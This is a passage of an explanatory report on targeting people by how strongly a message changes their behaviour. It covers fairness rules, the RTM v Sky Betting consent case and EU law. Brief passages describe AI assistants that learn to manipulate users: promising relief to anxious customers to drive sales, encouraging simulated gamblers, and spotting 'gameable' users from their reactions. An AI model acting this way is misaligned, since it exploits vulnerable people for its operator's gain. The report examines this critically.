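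Neither experiment measured targeting of vulnerable users. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the system couldn't match products to people's weaknesses. Both experiments also mainly compared advisers rather than kinds of people. Salvi and colleagues expect that an advertiser who matched products to people would do even better.

### When an instructed assistant also learns

Investigators need different methods to find instructed targeting and learned targeting. An instruction leaves a written record that an operator could be made to disclose, even if it contains no reference to vulnerable people. Learned targeting leaves no such record, so an investigator has to guess which user traits matter, send the model the same problem from users who differ in those traits, and compare the replies.

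An operator could also combine the two by giving an assistant a sales goal and then continuing to train it on which conversations end in a purchase. The assistant might begin with the habits that Jiang and colleagues recorded, such as promising relief to anxious customers. Training would strengthen that habit if anxious customers bought more after such a promise and weaken it if the promise put them off, so the assistant would then be targeting by effect in the full sense.

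## What fairness constraints equalize

A fairness constraint requires a targeting policy to treat certain groups alike in some measurable respect. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability that the law or a company's own policy protects. Researchers wrote most of these rules for systems that predict outcomes such as loan repayment, and later adapted them to systems that choose people by treatment effect. If effect targeting fills contact lists with vulnerable people, a regulator might hope one of these rules would prevent it.

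The shop with 10,000 customers has a message that raises the buying rate by 20 percentage points among its 1,000 compulsive buyers and by 6 among its 3,000 undecided customers. If the shop can contact 1,000 customers, effect targeting selects all the compulsive buyers and gains 200 sales. The customers can be divided into two protected groups of 5,000, A and B, in two ways. In the even split, each group has 500 compulsive buyers. In the uneven split, A has 800 and B has 200. In both splits, the rest of each group is divided equally among undecided, committed and uninterested customers.

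### Equal treatment rates

Write G for a person's group, and let Z be 1 if the shop contacts the person and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest rule, often called statistical parity, is

P(Z = 1 | G = A) = P(Z = 1 | G = B).

A company can build a fairness constraint into the program that chooses whom to target. In *Uplift modeling with continuous treatments*, De Vos, Bockel-Rickermann and colleagues (2025) require the average amount of treatment in one group to be between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the average in the other. If ε is 0, the averages must be equal. Raising ε lets the company trade some equality for profit.

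In the even split, effect targeting already contacts 10% of each group, so it satisfies the rule exactly even though everyone on the list is a compulsive buyer.

Without the rule, the shop contacts 16% of A and 4% of B in the uneven split. Under the rule, it contacts 500 people in each group. In A, it picks 500 of the 800 compulsive buyers and gains 100 sales. In B, it picks all 200 compulsive buyers and 300 undecided customers, and gains 58 sales (40 + 18). The number of compulsive buyers on the list falls from 1,000 to 700, and sales gained fall from 200 to 158.

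That improvement comes from the tight budget as much as from the rule. If the shop could afford 1,600 contacts, it could contact 16% of each group by choosing the 800 compulsive buyers in A, and the 200 compulsive buyers and 600 undecided customers in B. All 1,000 compulsive buyers would stay on the list, and the shop would gain 236 sales, the most it could gain from that many contacts even without the rule.

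Statistical parity also ignores who gets treated within each group. Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, raise this problem for homeless services in Los Angeles, which score people's vulnerability from 0 to 17. A policy could house equal shares of each race while passing over the most vulnerable people of every race. They suggest requiring equal rates among people with the same score instead. This is sensible for housing, but it would not change whom the shop contacts. Effect targeting contacts every compulsive buyer in both groups and nobody else, so equally vulnerable people in A and B are contacted at the same rate, even in the uneven split.

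### Equal outcomes

Another rule compares what people do once the policy is in place:

P(Y = 1 | G = A) = P(Y = 1 | G = B).

Idan and Li (2025), in *Responsible Uplift Modeling*, argue for such a rule with a hypothetical Amazon campaign that offers people a Whole Foods coupon for joining a new service. Amazon could offer the coupon to equal shares of Black and other customers and still sign up fewer Black customers, because premium grocers like Whole Foods are scarce in Black neighbourhoods. Idan and Li's method trains the uplift model with a penalty for unequal outcomes, so that the company can't hide discrimination in its choice of offer.

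Without the message, the shop's compulsive buyers buy less often than its other customers do on average, so in the uneven split 39.0% of A buy, compared with 40.2% of B. The rule therefore treats A, the group with more compulsive buyers, as the group that is missing out. The most profitable list that closes the gap gains about 170 sales and consists of 585 compulsive buyers from A, 200 from B, and 215 undecided customers from B.

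De Vos and colleagues use a version that equalizes the expected gain from treatment rather than the final outcome. The shop would then contact 538 compulsive buyers and gain about 135 sales.

Equal treatment rates and equal outcomes usually conflict, as Jo and colleagues prove. If the shop picked people at random within each group, equal treatment rates would lead to equal buying rates only if

(average effect in A − average effect in B) × share contacted = untreated rate in B − untreated rate in A.

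In the uneven split, the average effects are 5.7 and 3.7 points, and the untreated rates differ by 1.3 points. The shop would have to contact about 63% of each group, far more than its budget allows.

### Equal treatment among persuadables

Neither rule considers whom the treatment would change. A third compares only the persuadables in each group:

P(Z = 1 | Y(1) > Y(0), G = A) = P(Z = 1 | Y(1) > Y(0), G = B).

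Fairness researchers call the corresponding rule for predictions "equal opportunity". A lender satisfies it if people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. The lender sees who repays the loans it makes, so it can check the rule for those loans, but nobody sees who is a persuadable.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, prove that even unlimited experimental data generally can't settle whether a policy satisfies this rule. It becomes checkable if we assume that there are no do-not-disturbs. Every extra sale then comes from a persuadable, and so

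share of persuadables contacted = (extra sales among people contacted) / (extra sales if the shop contacted the whole group).

In the even split, this is 100/235, or 43%, for both groups. The list of compulsive buyers therefore passes.

Without the assumption, the earlier bounds on response types imply only that the 500 compulsive buyers contacted in each group include between 100 and 250 persuadables, and that the other 4,500 people include between 135 and 1,035. The true share of persuadables who are contacted could therefore be as low as 100/1,135, or 9%, or as high as 250/385, or 65%. Groups A and B could have identical experimental results even if their true shares differed by up to 56 points.

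Kallus and Zhou propose stating how many do-not-disturbs there might be and seeing how far the answer moves. If they make up at most 2% of each type of customer, the range narrows to between 31% and 45%. It is still wide because persuadables are rare, so miscounting a few changes the ratio a lot. In data from a French trial of job training, Kallus and Zhou found signs that an effect-based policy would disadvantage older job seekers. Older people who would have found work because of the training were up to 10 percentage points less likely to get a place than similar people under 26.

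Kadıoğlu and Michalský (2024), in *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth*, try to get round the missing information by making up the labels. Of six common fairness measures they list, only two can do without knowing who should have been treated. To supply the answer for the others, they wait until the campaign ends and then:

1. For each person contacted, take what the person did and subtract the model's prediction of what they would have done without contact.
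2. For each person not contacted, take the model's prediction of what they would have done with contact and subtract what they did.
3. Rank everyone by the result, and label as many people from the top as the campaign contacted. These are the people who "should" have been on the list.

The paper acknowledges that the labels inherit the uplift model's errors, but they can be badly wrong even when the model is perfect. In the shop, 600 committed customers who weren't contacted happen not to buy, and each scores 0.82 − 0 = 0.82. Each contacted compulsive buyer who buys scores 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The top 1,000 consists of the 600 committed customers and 400 compulsive buyers. If there are no do-not-disturbs, only 60 of those committed customers would have bought with the message, and only 160 of the compulsive buyers bought because of it, so 78% of the labels are wrong. The scores average out to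 the correct effect for each type of customer, but ranking individuals by score puts those who behaved unexpectedly at the top.

An audit based on these labels might still be roughly right by luck. In the uneven split, it would report that the shop contacted 53% of persuadables in A and 20% in B, close to the true 56% and 22%. But suppose compulsive buyers are evenly split, A has 2,500 of the 3,000 committed customers, and B has 2,000 of the undecided and 2,000 of the uninterested. The true shares are then 45% for A and 40% for B, but the audit would report 29% and 67%. This would lead an auditor to help A, although B has the lower true share.

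### Removing the attribute and its proxies

A company can also keep protected attributes out of its data. Ascarza and Israeli (2022), in *Eliminating Unintended Bias in Personalized Policies Using Bias-Eliminating Adapted Trees (BEAT)*, explain that this often fails because other characteristics correlate with the missing attribute. The system can therefore keep favouring one group, and nobody can detect it without the attribute. Removing the attribute sometimes makes the imbalance worse. The shop's list in the uneven split wouldn't change, because the shop picked people for buying compulsively and never looked at their group.

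Bias-eliminating adapted trees keep the protected attribute in the data but use it to restrain the model. They are a version of the causal forest that scores each possible split differently. In simplified form, the new score is

(difference in estimated effects) − γ × (difference in group makeup).

With a large γ, the forest avoids any split that would leave one side with more members of a protected group than the other, so it keeps only the differences in response that are unrelated to protected attributes. Ascarza and Israeli tested the method in simulations and in an online experiment with 3,146 participants.

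The penalty's effect on compulsive buyers depends on how they are split between the groups. In the uneven split, 80% of them belong to A, compared with 47% of everyone else, so a large γ stops the forest from separating them from other customers. If the shop can see only the type of customer, it then has one undivided group and must pick people at random. The list includes about 100 compulsive buyers, and the shop gains 47 sales from it. In the even split, separating compulsive buyers leaves the groups balanced, so the penalty is zero and all 1,000 go on the list.

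The table compares the rules in the uneven split. The row for persuadables assumes that there are no do-not-disturbs.

| Rule | Contacts in A | Contacts in B | Compulsive buyers contacted | Sales gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Equal treatment rates | 500 | 500 | 700 | 158 |
| Equal buying rates | 585 | 415 | 785 | 170 |
| Equal gains | 338 | 662 | 538 | 135 |
| Equal treatment among persuadables | 466 | 534 | 666 | 153 |
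| Bias-eliminating trees, large γ | about 500 | about 500 | about 100 | 47 |

In the even split, every row would show 500 contacts in each group, 1,000 compulsive buyers and 200 sales.

### When the treatment is a harm

These rules were designed for treatments that people want, such as job training, housing and discounts, to check whether each group was getting its share. Jo and colleagues assume outright that housing is expected to help anyone who gets it. Kallus and Zhou define Y = 1 as an outcome that is good for the person, and connect their rule to the idea that people who stand to benefit from a public programme have a claim to it.

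A compulsive buyer who buys only under pressure also has Y(1) > Y(0), but has no claim to being pressured. When Y is a sale, equal treatment among persuadables makes exploitable people in every group equally likely to be exploited. In the uneven split, an auditor using this rule would find that the shop reaches 56% of persuadables in group A but only 22% in group B, and would conclude that the shop was neglecting B.

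The same reversal affects arguments for favouring a disadvantaged group. *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments* (2020) studies test scores and school funding in American counties. It finds that giving more funding to counties with a high share of Black families could raise scores more fairly, because scores there responded more to it. A stronger response is a good reason to give a group more school funding, but it would be a bad reason to show the group more adverts for payday loans.

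Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) make the general point with a satire, *A Mulching Proposal*, in which a fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, turns old people into food. Its algorithm identifies people over 60 with few social ties, and drones collect them. The researchers audit the algorithm for fairness across 30 combinations of race and gender, and find that it selects 44.6% of white cisgender men but under 4% of people in every transgender and non-binary group. After the company's engineers add data on 3,000 more people, the rates for all 30 groups lie between 41% and 57%.

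The rate for white cisgender men is the same after the audit as before. The company equalized the rates by selecting more of everyone else, much as the shop with 1,600 contacts did by adding people in B. The company also becomes accountable and transparent, in a sense. People selected by the drone hear an explanation and have ten seconds to object, and their relatives have 30 days to appeal. Near the end, the paper includes an imagined critic's complaint that its approach ignores "whether murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle".

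The satire shows that a system can pass a fairness audit and still be monstrous, though not that audits are useless. Its case is also simpler than the shop's, because mulching harms everyone it selects. The shop's message harms some people and is a minor convenience to others, so it matters a great deal who receives it.

### What group comparisons can catch

Some of the best evidence of harmful targeting has come from comparing groups, such as the comparisons showing that credit-card letters went to less-educated households and voter-suppression adverts to non-white voters. Neither comparison required access to the sender's model. If vulnerability is much more common among older, disabled or poorer people, a list that concentrates on vulnerable people will include a disproportionate number from those groups. An audit can detect that imbalance and give a regulator a reason to look further.

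How unbalanced the split must be to fail depends on the test. A common American guideline, written for hiring, treats a gap as substantial when one group's rate is less than 80% of another's. The uneven split falls far short of that, since 4% is only 25% of 16%. But the shop would pass if the group with fewer compulsive buyers had at least 445 of the 1,000. Kadıoğlu and Michalský also list a test that allows two rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points. With 1,000 contacts and groups of 5,000, the difference can't exceed 20 points, so the shop would pass even if everyone it contacted were in A.

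Auditors who want to know whether a group responds unusually strongly often average the model's predicted effects for its members. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, show that this average can be wrong for the group even when the data come from a randomized experiment and the model is correctly specified. Models are fitted for accuracy across the whole population and tend to shrink differences between people, so a small group with a large effect can look ordinary. The remedy is to compare the group's treated and untreated members directly in the experimental data. That comparison is noisy for a small group, and Persson and colleagues warn that correcting the model by the full apparent error can make its predictions worse.

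### Making vulnerability the protected attribute

A more direct response is to make vulnerable people a protected group, with G recording whether someone is a compulsive buyer. The choice of rule then matters far more than it did for A and B.

| Rule | Compulsive buyers contacted | Others contacted | Sales gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment rates | 100 | 900 | 74 |
| Equal treatment among persuadables | 182 | 818 | 85 |
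| Equal buying rates | 548 | 452 | 137 |

Equal treatment rates reduce the number of compulsive buyers on the list to a tenth, and the shop still gains more than the 60 sales it would get by excluding them all. This works however compulsive buyers are spread across races or ages.

The other two rules are much worse. Compulsive buyers are more likely to be persuadable, so equal treatment among persuadables makes the shop contact compulsive buyers at twice the rate of other customers. Without the message, 30% of compulsive buyers buy, compared with 41% of other customers, so equal buying rates would perversely require the shop to sell more to compulsive buyers.

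All three rules would also forbid the shop to leave every compulsive buyer alone. If it contacted none of them and 1,000 others, the treatment rates would be 0% and 11%, which is unequal. A rule meant to protect people from a harm should set a ceiling instead:

P(Z = 1 | vulnerable) ≤ P(Z = 1 | not vulnerable).

A fairness constraint that equalizes rates permits a rate of zero, but it also allows a shop to pressure 100 compulsive buyers. This is why some laws ban exploiting people's age or disability instead of limiting how often it happens.

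Each of these rules needs a record of who is vulnerable. The shop has no such record, and late-night browsing is only a rough proxy for vulnerability. A better record would make the rules work better, but it would also give an unscrupulous seller a list of people to target.

### Asking what people prefer

Parity rules never ask whether anyone wants the treatment. Preference-based rules do. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have what someone else got:

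uᵢ(Zᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Zⱼ) for every pair of people i and j,

where uᵢ(1) is how much person i values being contacted and uᵢ(0) is how much they value being left alone. A compulsive buyer who would rather be left alone envies every customer who isn't on the list. Effect targeting therefore fails this test in the even split, where it passed all the others.

The test has to compare individuals. Effect targeting would again pass a weaker test of whether members of A would prefer the rule that the shop applies to B, because the shop applies the same rule to both groups. But comparing individuals is demanding, because the test fails whenever everyone wants a voucher and there aren't enough, since those who miss out envy those who get one. For harms, it would be enough to require that nobody on the list would rather be off it.

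It also matters whose preferences a system respects and what those preferences are about. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), a satirical successor to the mulching paper, proposes a model that its operators can steer towards any society's values, because one society might choose to mulch the elderly and another might choose women or immigrants. A system can respect a population's preferences about what happens to *other* people and still treat those people dreadfully. Envy-freeness at least gives some weight to each person's view of their own treatment.

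Suppose the shop asks each customer whether they want to be contacted. The message itself may change the answer. A preference is then like any other outcome, with one value if the person gets the treatment and another if they don't. Say that 100 of the 1,000 compulsive buyers would welcome the message if asked beforehand, and 600 say afterwards that they are glad they got it. The shop then contacted 900 people against their wishes if we go by their earlier preferences, but 400 if we go by their later ones.

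Relying on later preferences gives the shop a bad incentive. A more powerful message that leaves 900 people glad would reduce complaints to 100, so the shop does better on the test the more it changes what people want. The chatbot that learned to encourage simulated gamblers because they approved is an example of the behavior this incentive can produce.

Using people's earlier preferences avoids this problem but can rule out good influences. A patient who dreads weekly blood-pressure readings may be grateful for them a year later, and most education changes what people want. Some people also have no settled preference to consult. Someone trying to give up gambling may want no casino adverts at noon and look for them at midnight, even if no advertiser has influenced them.

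The shop could require a person's approval both before and after the message, and explain how the message worked before asking the second time. In the e-book experiment, some people who had kept their book changed their minds once they learned what the chatbot had been doing. Asking twice would protect people from a message whose effect wears off when they understand it, but it would also block some influences they would come to value. It would not protect someone who wanted the message beforehand and still has the craving after the explanation.

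An experiment can show how much a message changes preferences on average by asking contacted and uncontacted customers the same question. As with sales, though, the result doesn't show whether the message informed people or pressured them.

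## What consent rules can and cannot do

European and British law already requires companies to get people's consent before sending them many kinds of marketing. Consent rules could also limit effect targeting by letting people decide for themselves, without anyone having to keep a record of who is vulnerable. But they work badly if the people who most need protection are also the quickest to agree.

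### What counts as consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs one of six lawful bases to process personal data. One is consent, and another is the organisation's "legitimate interests", which it can rely on without asking permission. It must, however, weigh those interests against the interests of the person whose data it is processing.

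Consent means a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of someone's wishes, made through a statement or a clear action. The organisation must prove that it got consent, and the person can withdraw it at any time. Separate rules, known in Britain as PECR, require consent for most cookies (small files that let a website recognise a browser) and most marketing emails. One exception lets a company email existing customers about similar products if it gives them an easy way to refuse.

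The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), the leading English judgment on consent, describes how the EU's highest court has applied these words. In Planet 49, an online lottery used a pre-ticked box to get permission for advertising cookies, and the EU court held that failing to untick a box isn't consent. In another case, a Romanian phone company made customers fill in an extra form if they didn't want it to keep copies of their identity documents. The court held that this unduly affected their freedom to refuse. A company therefore can't get consent through a default, the tactic that produced the clearest differences between groups in the experiments on consumers.

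The GDPR also gives everyone a right to object to direct marketing, including any profiling done for it. The person needs no reason, and the company must stop even if it never relied on consent. Predicting how much an email will change someone's purchases is profiling of this kind, so a customer who objects should drop out of the scoring as well as the mailing list. But this right protects only people who use it, so anyone who does nothing stays on the list.

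### The gambler who ticked the boxes

A claim against Sky Betting and Gaming, a British online bookmaker, tested whether consent rules protect someone with an addiction. The claimant, anonymised as RTM, said that between 2017 and early 2019 the company used his data to profile him and send him marketing that fed his compulsive gambling. He said this led him to gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have.

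The company kept around 500 continuously updated data points on each customer, according to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling*. It used them to build propensity models, including one that predicted whether a customer who bet on sports outside matches would also bet during them. The marketing team used the result to judge who would be receptive to encouragement. The team was therefore using a customer's propensity to bet as a stand-in for a treatment effect, which is how much an email would change their betting.

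The company also monitored how customers responded to its campaigns, in what the High Court called "something of a continuous feedback loop" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *High Court*). The company's witnesses accepted that some "high-value" customers might also be those most at risk of harm. The company had a system for stopping marketing to people at high risk, but it never stopped the marketing to RTM. Its financial triggers were too high for a man of his means to reach, even when he was spending everything he had.

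The company argued that he had agreed. When he activated his account in April 2017, he clicked "accept and close" on a banner about cookies. He got no direct marketing for three months, either because he had opted out or because he hadn't opted in. On 26 July the company recorded a change in his preferences, and two days later the marketing began. He received an average of two emails a day, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). In April 2018, before the GDPR took effect, the company asked customers to consent again. Its records show that he ticked four boxes confirming that he had read and accepted the new terms and privacy notice. He then chose to keep his current marketing preferences. He remembered none of this, and said he would have ticked the boxes to make the material go away.

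In January 2025 the High Court ruled for RTM. Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that the 2018 process was clear enough for the company to assume that most customers who ticked the boxes had made a real choice. But she held that a company can't rely on what is probably true of its customers when one of them shows that his own consent was defective. RTM had clicked without thinking about his data, and his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose. She called the decision perhaps "a fine balance", but found that his consent fell below the legal standard.

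She also found that his responsiveness to the marketing was "intimately bound up with his own problematic gambling behaviour". In the earlier notation, she in effect found that much of his shift s was v, the part that comes from a weakness. She based the finding on his evidence about his own life, which no treatment-effect estimate would have contained.

### Why the Court of Appeal disagreed

On 21 April 2026 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision. Lord Justice Warby held that consent is something a person does, such as ticking a box, not a state of mind. Whether it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous depends on what the two sides communicated and the general structure of their relationship. A company doesn't have to prove what the customer was thinking, and the customer's individual vulnerability is irrelevant to consent.

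The reasoning rested partly on the wording of the law, which defines consent as an "indication" of wishes, and partly on practical concerns. No website could guarantee that every customer who ticked a box had made a fully autonomous choice. If the law required that, sellers of alcohol would face the same legal risk as bookmakers, and so would any company whose customer ticked the box under pressure from a blackmailer. Warby thought it unlikely that legislators had meant to write a rule that nobody could be sure of obeying.

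He also pointed out that the law normally holds adults with mental capacity to their decisions, including unwise ones. Collins Rice had accepted that RTM wanted the marketing, and perhaps craved it, but saw the craving as the reason his agreement wasn't free. Warby doubted that wanting something so much could make agreement to it less free when the company had neither deceived nor pressured RTM. This is the earlier problem of the gambler who wants no casino adverts at noon and looks for them at midnight. The objective test settles it on the basis of the gambler's clicks alone.

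The practical argument is strong when a company cannot know that a customer is in trouble, but weaker for a bookmaker that records every bet. The company and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had suggested a compromise in which vulnerability would count if the company knew or should have known about it. Warby rejected this too, because it would make one party's knowledge part of the test for whether the other had consented, and companies would often have to prove that they hadn't known something.

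The appeal also succeeded on other grounds. RTM had never argued that his addiction made his consent invalid, so the company hadn't had a proper chance to answer the point. And the evidence was that the company built its customer profiles mainly from people's transactions, not from cookies.

### Fairness as another route

Warby suggested that the law could protect vulnerable customers in other ways. If a customer tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose, ticking a consent box later might not count as unambiguous consent. And since the GDPR requires data processing to be fair as well as lawful, it is arguably unfair to process a person's data when the company knows, or should know, that their will has been overborne. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises companies that have signs of a customer's vulnerability to record how they respond, because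 valid consent may not be a sufficient defence.

These remarks don't bind later courts. RTM hadn't argued his case that way, since his own complaints of unfairness were about the information the company gave him in its privacy notices. The Court of Appeal set aside the judgment in his favour and sent the case back to the High Court with those complaints undecided.

Fairness claims looked more promising after July 2026, when the same court ruled for the businessman Dale Vince against the publisher of the Daily Mail. The newspaper had put a headline about a "sex harassment" donor above photographs of Vince, who was not that donor. Solicitors Journal's *Vince v Associated Newspapers* reports that neither side could cite an earlier successful claim of this kind in Britain or the rest of Europe. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the judges declined to set a general test for fairness but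 said it involves the context, the balance of interests and the person's reasonable expectations. A gambler probably expects a bookmaker to send him offers, but he may not expect it to treat his loss of control as a sign that he is a good customer.

A claimant would still need to show what the company should have known. Evans, in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (November 2026), reported a lawyer's view that the ruling on Luke Ashton's suicide had narrowed the circumstances in which a court will treat an operator as knowing about a customer's disorder. That was a negligence case, and judges may treat knowledge differently in data protection cases. But effect targeting makes the question harder, because the company's information is about groups. In the invented shop, a third of the late-night browsers were compulsive buyers. Warby's remarks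 leave open whether a shop that had worked this out "should have known" that a particular late-night browser was one of them.

The objective test for consent still stands, but the UK Supreme Court may change it. On 28 September 2026, the court gave RTM permission to appeal in part. Its case summary, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), lists three issues, including whether consent has a subjective element, but doesn't specify which the court will hear.

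### Consent as a response

Whichever test the courts adopt, consent changes who is available to target. Suppose the shop with 10,000 customers must get consent before it contacts anyone, and that 90% of its 1,000 compulsive buyers agree, compared with 50% of everyone else. The pool then contains 900 compulsive buyers and 4,500 others, so the compulsive buyers' share rises from 10% to about 17%:

900 / (900 + 4,500) = 0.167.

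With a budget of 1,000 contacts, effect targeting picks all 900 compulsive buyers who agreed, plus 100 undecided customers. The shop gains 186 sales, only 14 fewer than it would without a consent rule.

The table shows what happens at other rates of consent among compulsive buyers. Half of the other customers agree in every row.

| Compulsive buyers who agree | Their share of the pool | Their share of the 1,000 contacts | Sales gained |
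|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 90% | 186 |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 130 |
| 20% | 4% | 20% | 88 |
| 10% | 2% | 10% | 74 |

Compulsive buyers make up half the contact list, so if they are as likely to consent as anyone else, they will also make up half of those who consent. Their number would fall to the 100 or so that a random list would include only if nine in ten of them refused.

The shop can also influence how many customers agree. A consent screen is a treatment, and the shop can test different versions on random groups of customers, as it does with any other page. Suppose one version gets the rates in the first row and another gets those in the second. If the shop judges the versions by later sales, it will keep the first, which brings in 56 more sales. All the extra sales come from compulsive buyers who agreed to the first version and would have refused the second, but the shop can make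 this choice without knowing that these people exist.

The objective test rules out screens that mislead people or make refusing much harder than accepting, so a regulator could act against many of the dark patterns described earlier. But a clear screen can still appear at a moment when someone badly wants what is behind it. Collins Rice thought RTM may have given the matter as little attention as he could in order to get on with gambling. A clear screen passes the test even if people in that state are more likely to agree to it.

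The 90% figure is invented, and real vulnerable people may sometimes be warier than others. RTM may have opted out at first. But a single change to his preferences in July 2017 started emails that continued for well over a year, so a person who refuses on most days can still end up in the pool.

### Scoring people who refused

If a customer refuses to take part in the shop's experiment, the shop can still estimate how similar people respond. It fits its model to the customers who agreed, and the model gives an estimate of τ(x) for any x, including the characteristics of someone who refused. In their 2014 chapter *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum call the general problem the "tyranny of the minority", because the few people who disclose something about themselves allow a company to infer it about everyone who resembles them.

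The minority can be very small. By the earlier arithmetic, detecting that an effect is 2 percentage points larger in one half of the customers than in the other takes about 78,000 people, which is less than 1% of the users on a platform with 10 million. One person's refusal makes almost no difference to the result. If 10,000 people in a group got the message and one of them withdraws their data, the group's estimated buying rate changes by at most about 0.01 percentage points.

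The estimates may be less accurate for people who refused, because refusing is itself informative. Take the shop's 1,500 late-night browsers, of whom 500 are compulsive buyers and 1,000 are undecided. At the consent rates of 90% and 50%, 450 compulsive and 500 undecided customers agree, and their average effect is

(450 × 20 + 500 × 6) / 950 = 12.6 points.

The late-night browsers who refuse consent are 50 compulsive and 500 undecided customers, with an average effect of only 7.3 points. A model fitted to the late-night browsers who consent would greatly overestimate how easily those who refuse could be swayed. Those who refuse would still be worth contacting if the shop were allowed to, since 7.3 points is more than the 6 it gains from an undecided customer.

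The law restricts what the shop can do with such a score. Scoring an identifiable customer counts as processing their personal data, so the shop needs a lawful basis for it, and it can't score someone for direct marketing after they have objected. These limits matter more for emails and phone calls than when the customer comes to the shop. The shop learned from its experiment that late-night browsers respond most to a countdown clock, so it can show the clock to everyone who visits after midnight while knowing hardly anything about them.

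A chatbot needs even less from a stored profile. The model Williams and colleagues trained could identify gameable users from their reactions during the conversation. Refusing every kind of tracking would not have kept those reactions from the model, because users had to talk to it to use it.

### Telling people that they are being scored

RTM's case also shows how little people may understand about what they have accepted. The company's privacy notice told customers that it would use their information for tailored advertising, yet Collins Rice accepted that RTM was "genuinely astounded" by the scale of the profiling, and even by its existence.

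"Tailored advertising" could mean showing football offers to people who bet on football, or finding the customers whose betting rises most after an email. Someone might accept the first and refuse the second, but they can't make that choice if a notice uses the same phrase for both. The law requires more detail for cookies. Under the Planet 49 ruling, people must get enough information to understand how the cookies work. A comparable notice for effect targeting might read: "We test which customers buy more when we contact them, and use your records to estimate whether you are one of them." Companies rarely put it so plainly. Meta explains its incremental setting, but only in help text for advertisers.

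Vulnerable customers most need to know why people like them respond, but even that notice wouldn't tell them, because the shop doesn't know either.

Greater openness might also do less than its supporters hope. The pop-up warnings that Carrella and colleagues tested didn't remove the advantage of matched political adverts, and more than half of the readers in the e-book experiment chose a sponsored book despite labels and a warning.

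These results may have an innocent explanation. If a matched advert does better because its style suits the reader, a warned reader has no mistake to correct and may reasonably go on liking it. The experiment by Carrella and colleagues therefore doesn't show that warnings are useless against a message that works through a reader's weakness, but it does count against assuming that disclosure neutralises targeting. A warning also arrives after the sender has chosen the person and the message, whereas a request for consent at least comes early enough for the person to say no.

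### A consent rule for political adverts

The EU has applied a stricter consent rule to political advertising since 10 October 2025. Its regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising covers the use of personal data to select who sees an online political advert or to decide how a platform delivers it. For these purposes, a platform may use only data that it collected from the person concerned, and only with that person's separate, explicit consent to political advertising. Someone who refuses must be able to use an equivalent version of the service without political adverts. The regulation also forbids profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions, even with the person's consent.

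These rules deal with some of the problems above. A platform needs permission from each person it targets, so it can't rely on other people's consent to target someone who refused. It also can't bury the request in its general terms. The notice with a targeted advert has to explain the logic and main parameters of the targeting, including whether the sender used AI, which should make it harder to describe the targeting only with a vague phrase like "tailored advertising".

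The largest platforms responded by leaving the market. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU before the rules took effect, and Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025 that also covered adverts about social issues. Both complained of legal uncertainty and of requirements that would be hard to meet. Few Europeans could therefore give or refuse the new consent on those platforms, and the rule worked more like a ban on paid political adverts there.

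Whether that was a good result depends on what the adverts did. It removed a channel for voter-suppression adverts like those American researchers recorded in 2016, at least for advertisers who obey the rules. It also removed adverts like the Oregon ones, which tell voters something true about a politician they had misunderstood. A small party that can't afford television may lose more from this than a large one. Platforms still rank ordinary posts by their own predictions of what will hold people's attention, and parties can still send messages to their own members.

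The episode doesn't show that consent rules put an end to targeting in general. Political adverts bring in a small part of these companies' revenue, so the companies could drop them at little cost. If the same rule covered ordinary commercial adverts, they would have far more reason to find a way to comply and to work hard at getting people to consent.

### The case for consent

Consent rules let people opt out of marketing. A gambler who objects at noon, when their resolve is strong, should get no marketing emails at midnight, even if their resolve has weakened by then. This protection doesn't require anyone to diagnose an addiction, and it suits people whose problems come and go. But they can usually reverse their choice in a moment, as RTM apparently did.

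Consent rules are also comparatively easy to enforce, because it is much simpler to prove that a cookie loaded before a customer agreed to it than to prove that a company exploited someone with an email. In September 2024 the Information Commissioner reprimanded Sky Betting and Gaming for sharing customers' data through advertising cookies without their consent during seven weeks of 2023. The regulator could do this even though, according to Computer Weekly, it found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

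When people refuse consent, senders also have less data, which can help even the people they continue to target. In the earlier example, a shop that could see only who browsed late at night contacted about 333 compulsive buyers instead of 1,000. If a consent rule kept the browsing data from the shop too, its contact list would be closer to a random one.

How much refusing consent helps depends on where the revealing data come from. Cookies and data brokers supply facts about what a person does elsewhere, and a refusal can cut those off. But a bookmaker needs a record of each bet to pay out, and those records are probably the best evidence of a gambling problem that any company holds. Sky Betting and Gaming built its profiles mainly from such records. The Court of Appeal noted that no evidence linked cookie data to the emails RTM complained about, so refusing the cookies might not have changed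 any of them. He could have stopped the emails by using his right to object to marketing.

Neither right helps people whom a company prefers to leave alone. The phone customers on poor plans were losing money because nobody called them, and refusing marketing would have given the company one more reason not to call.

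## Rules and designs aimed at exploitation itself

Some laws forbid certain ways of influencing people, regardless of consent. The broadest is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Its first two bans cover manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

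### What the AI Act forbids

Article 5(1)(a) is about how a system influences people. It applies only if all of these are true:

1. A company supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
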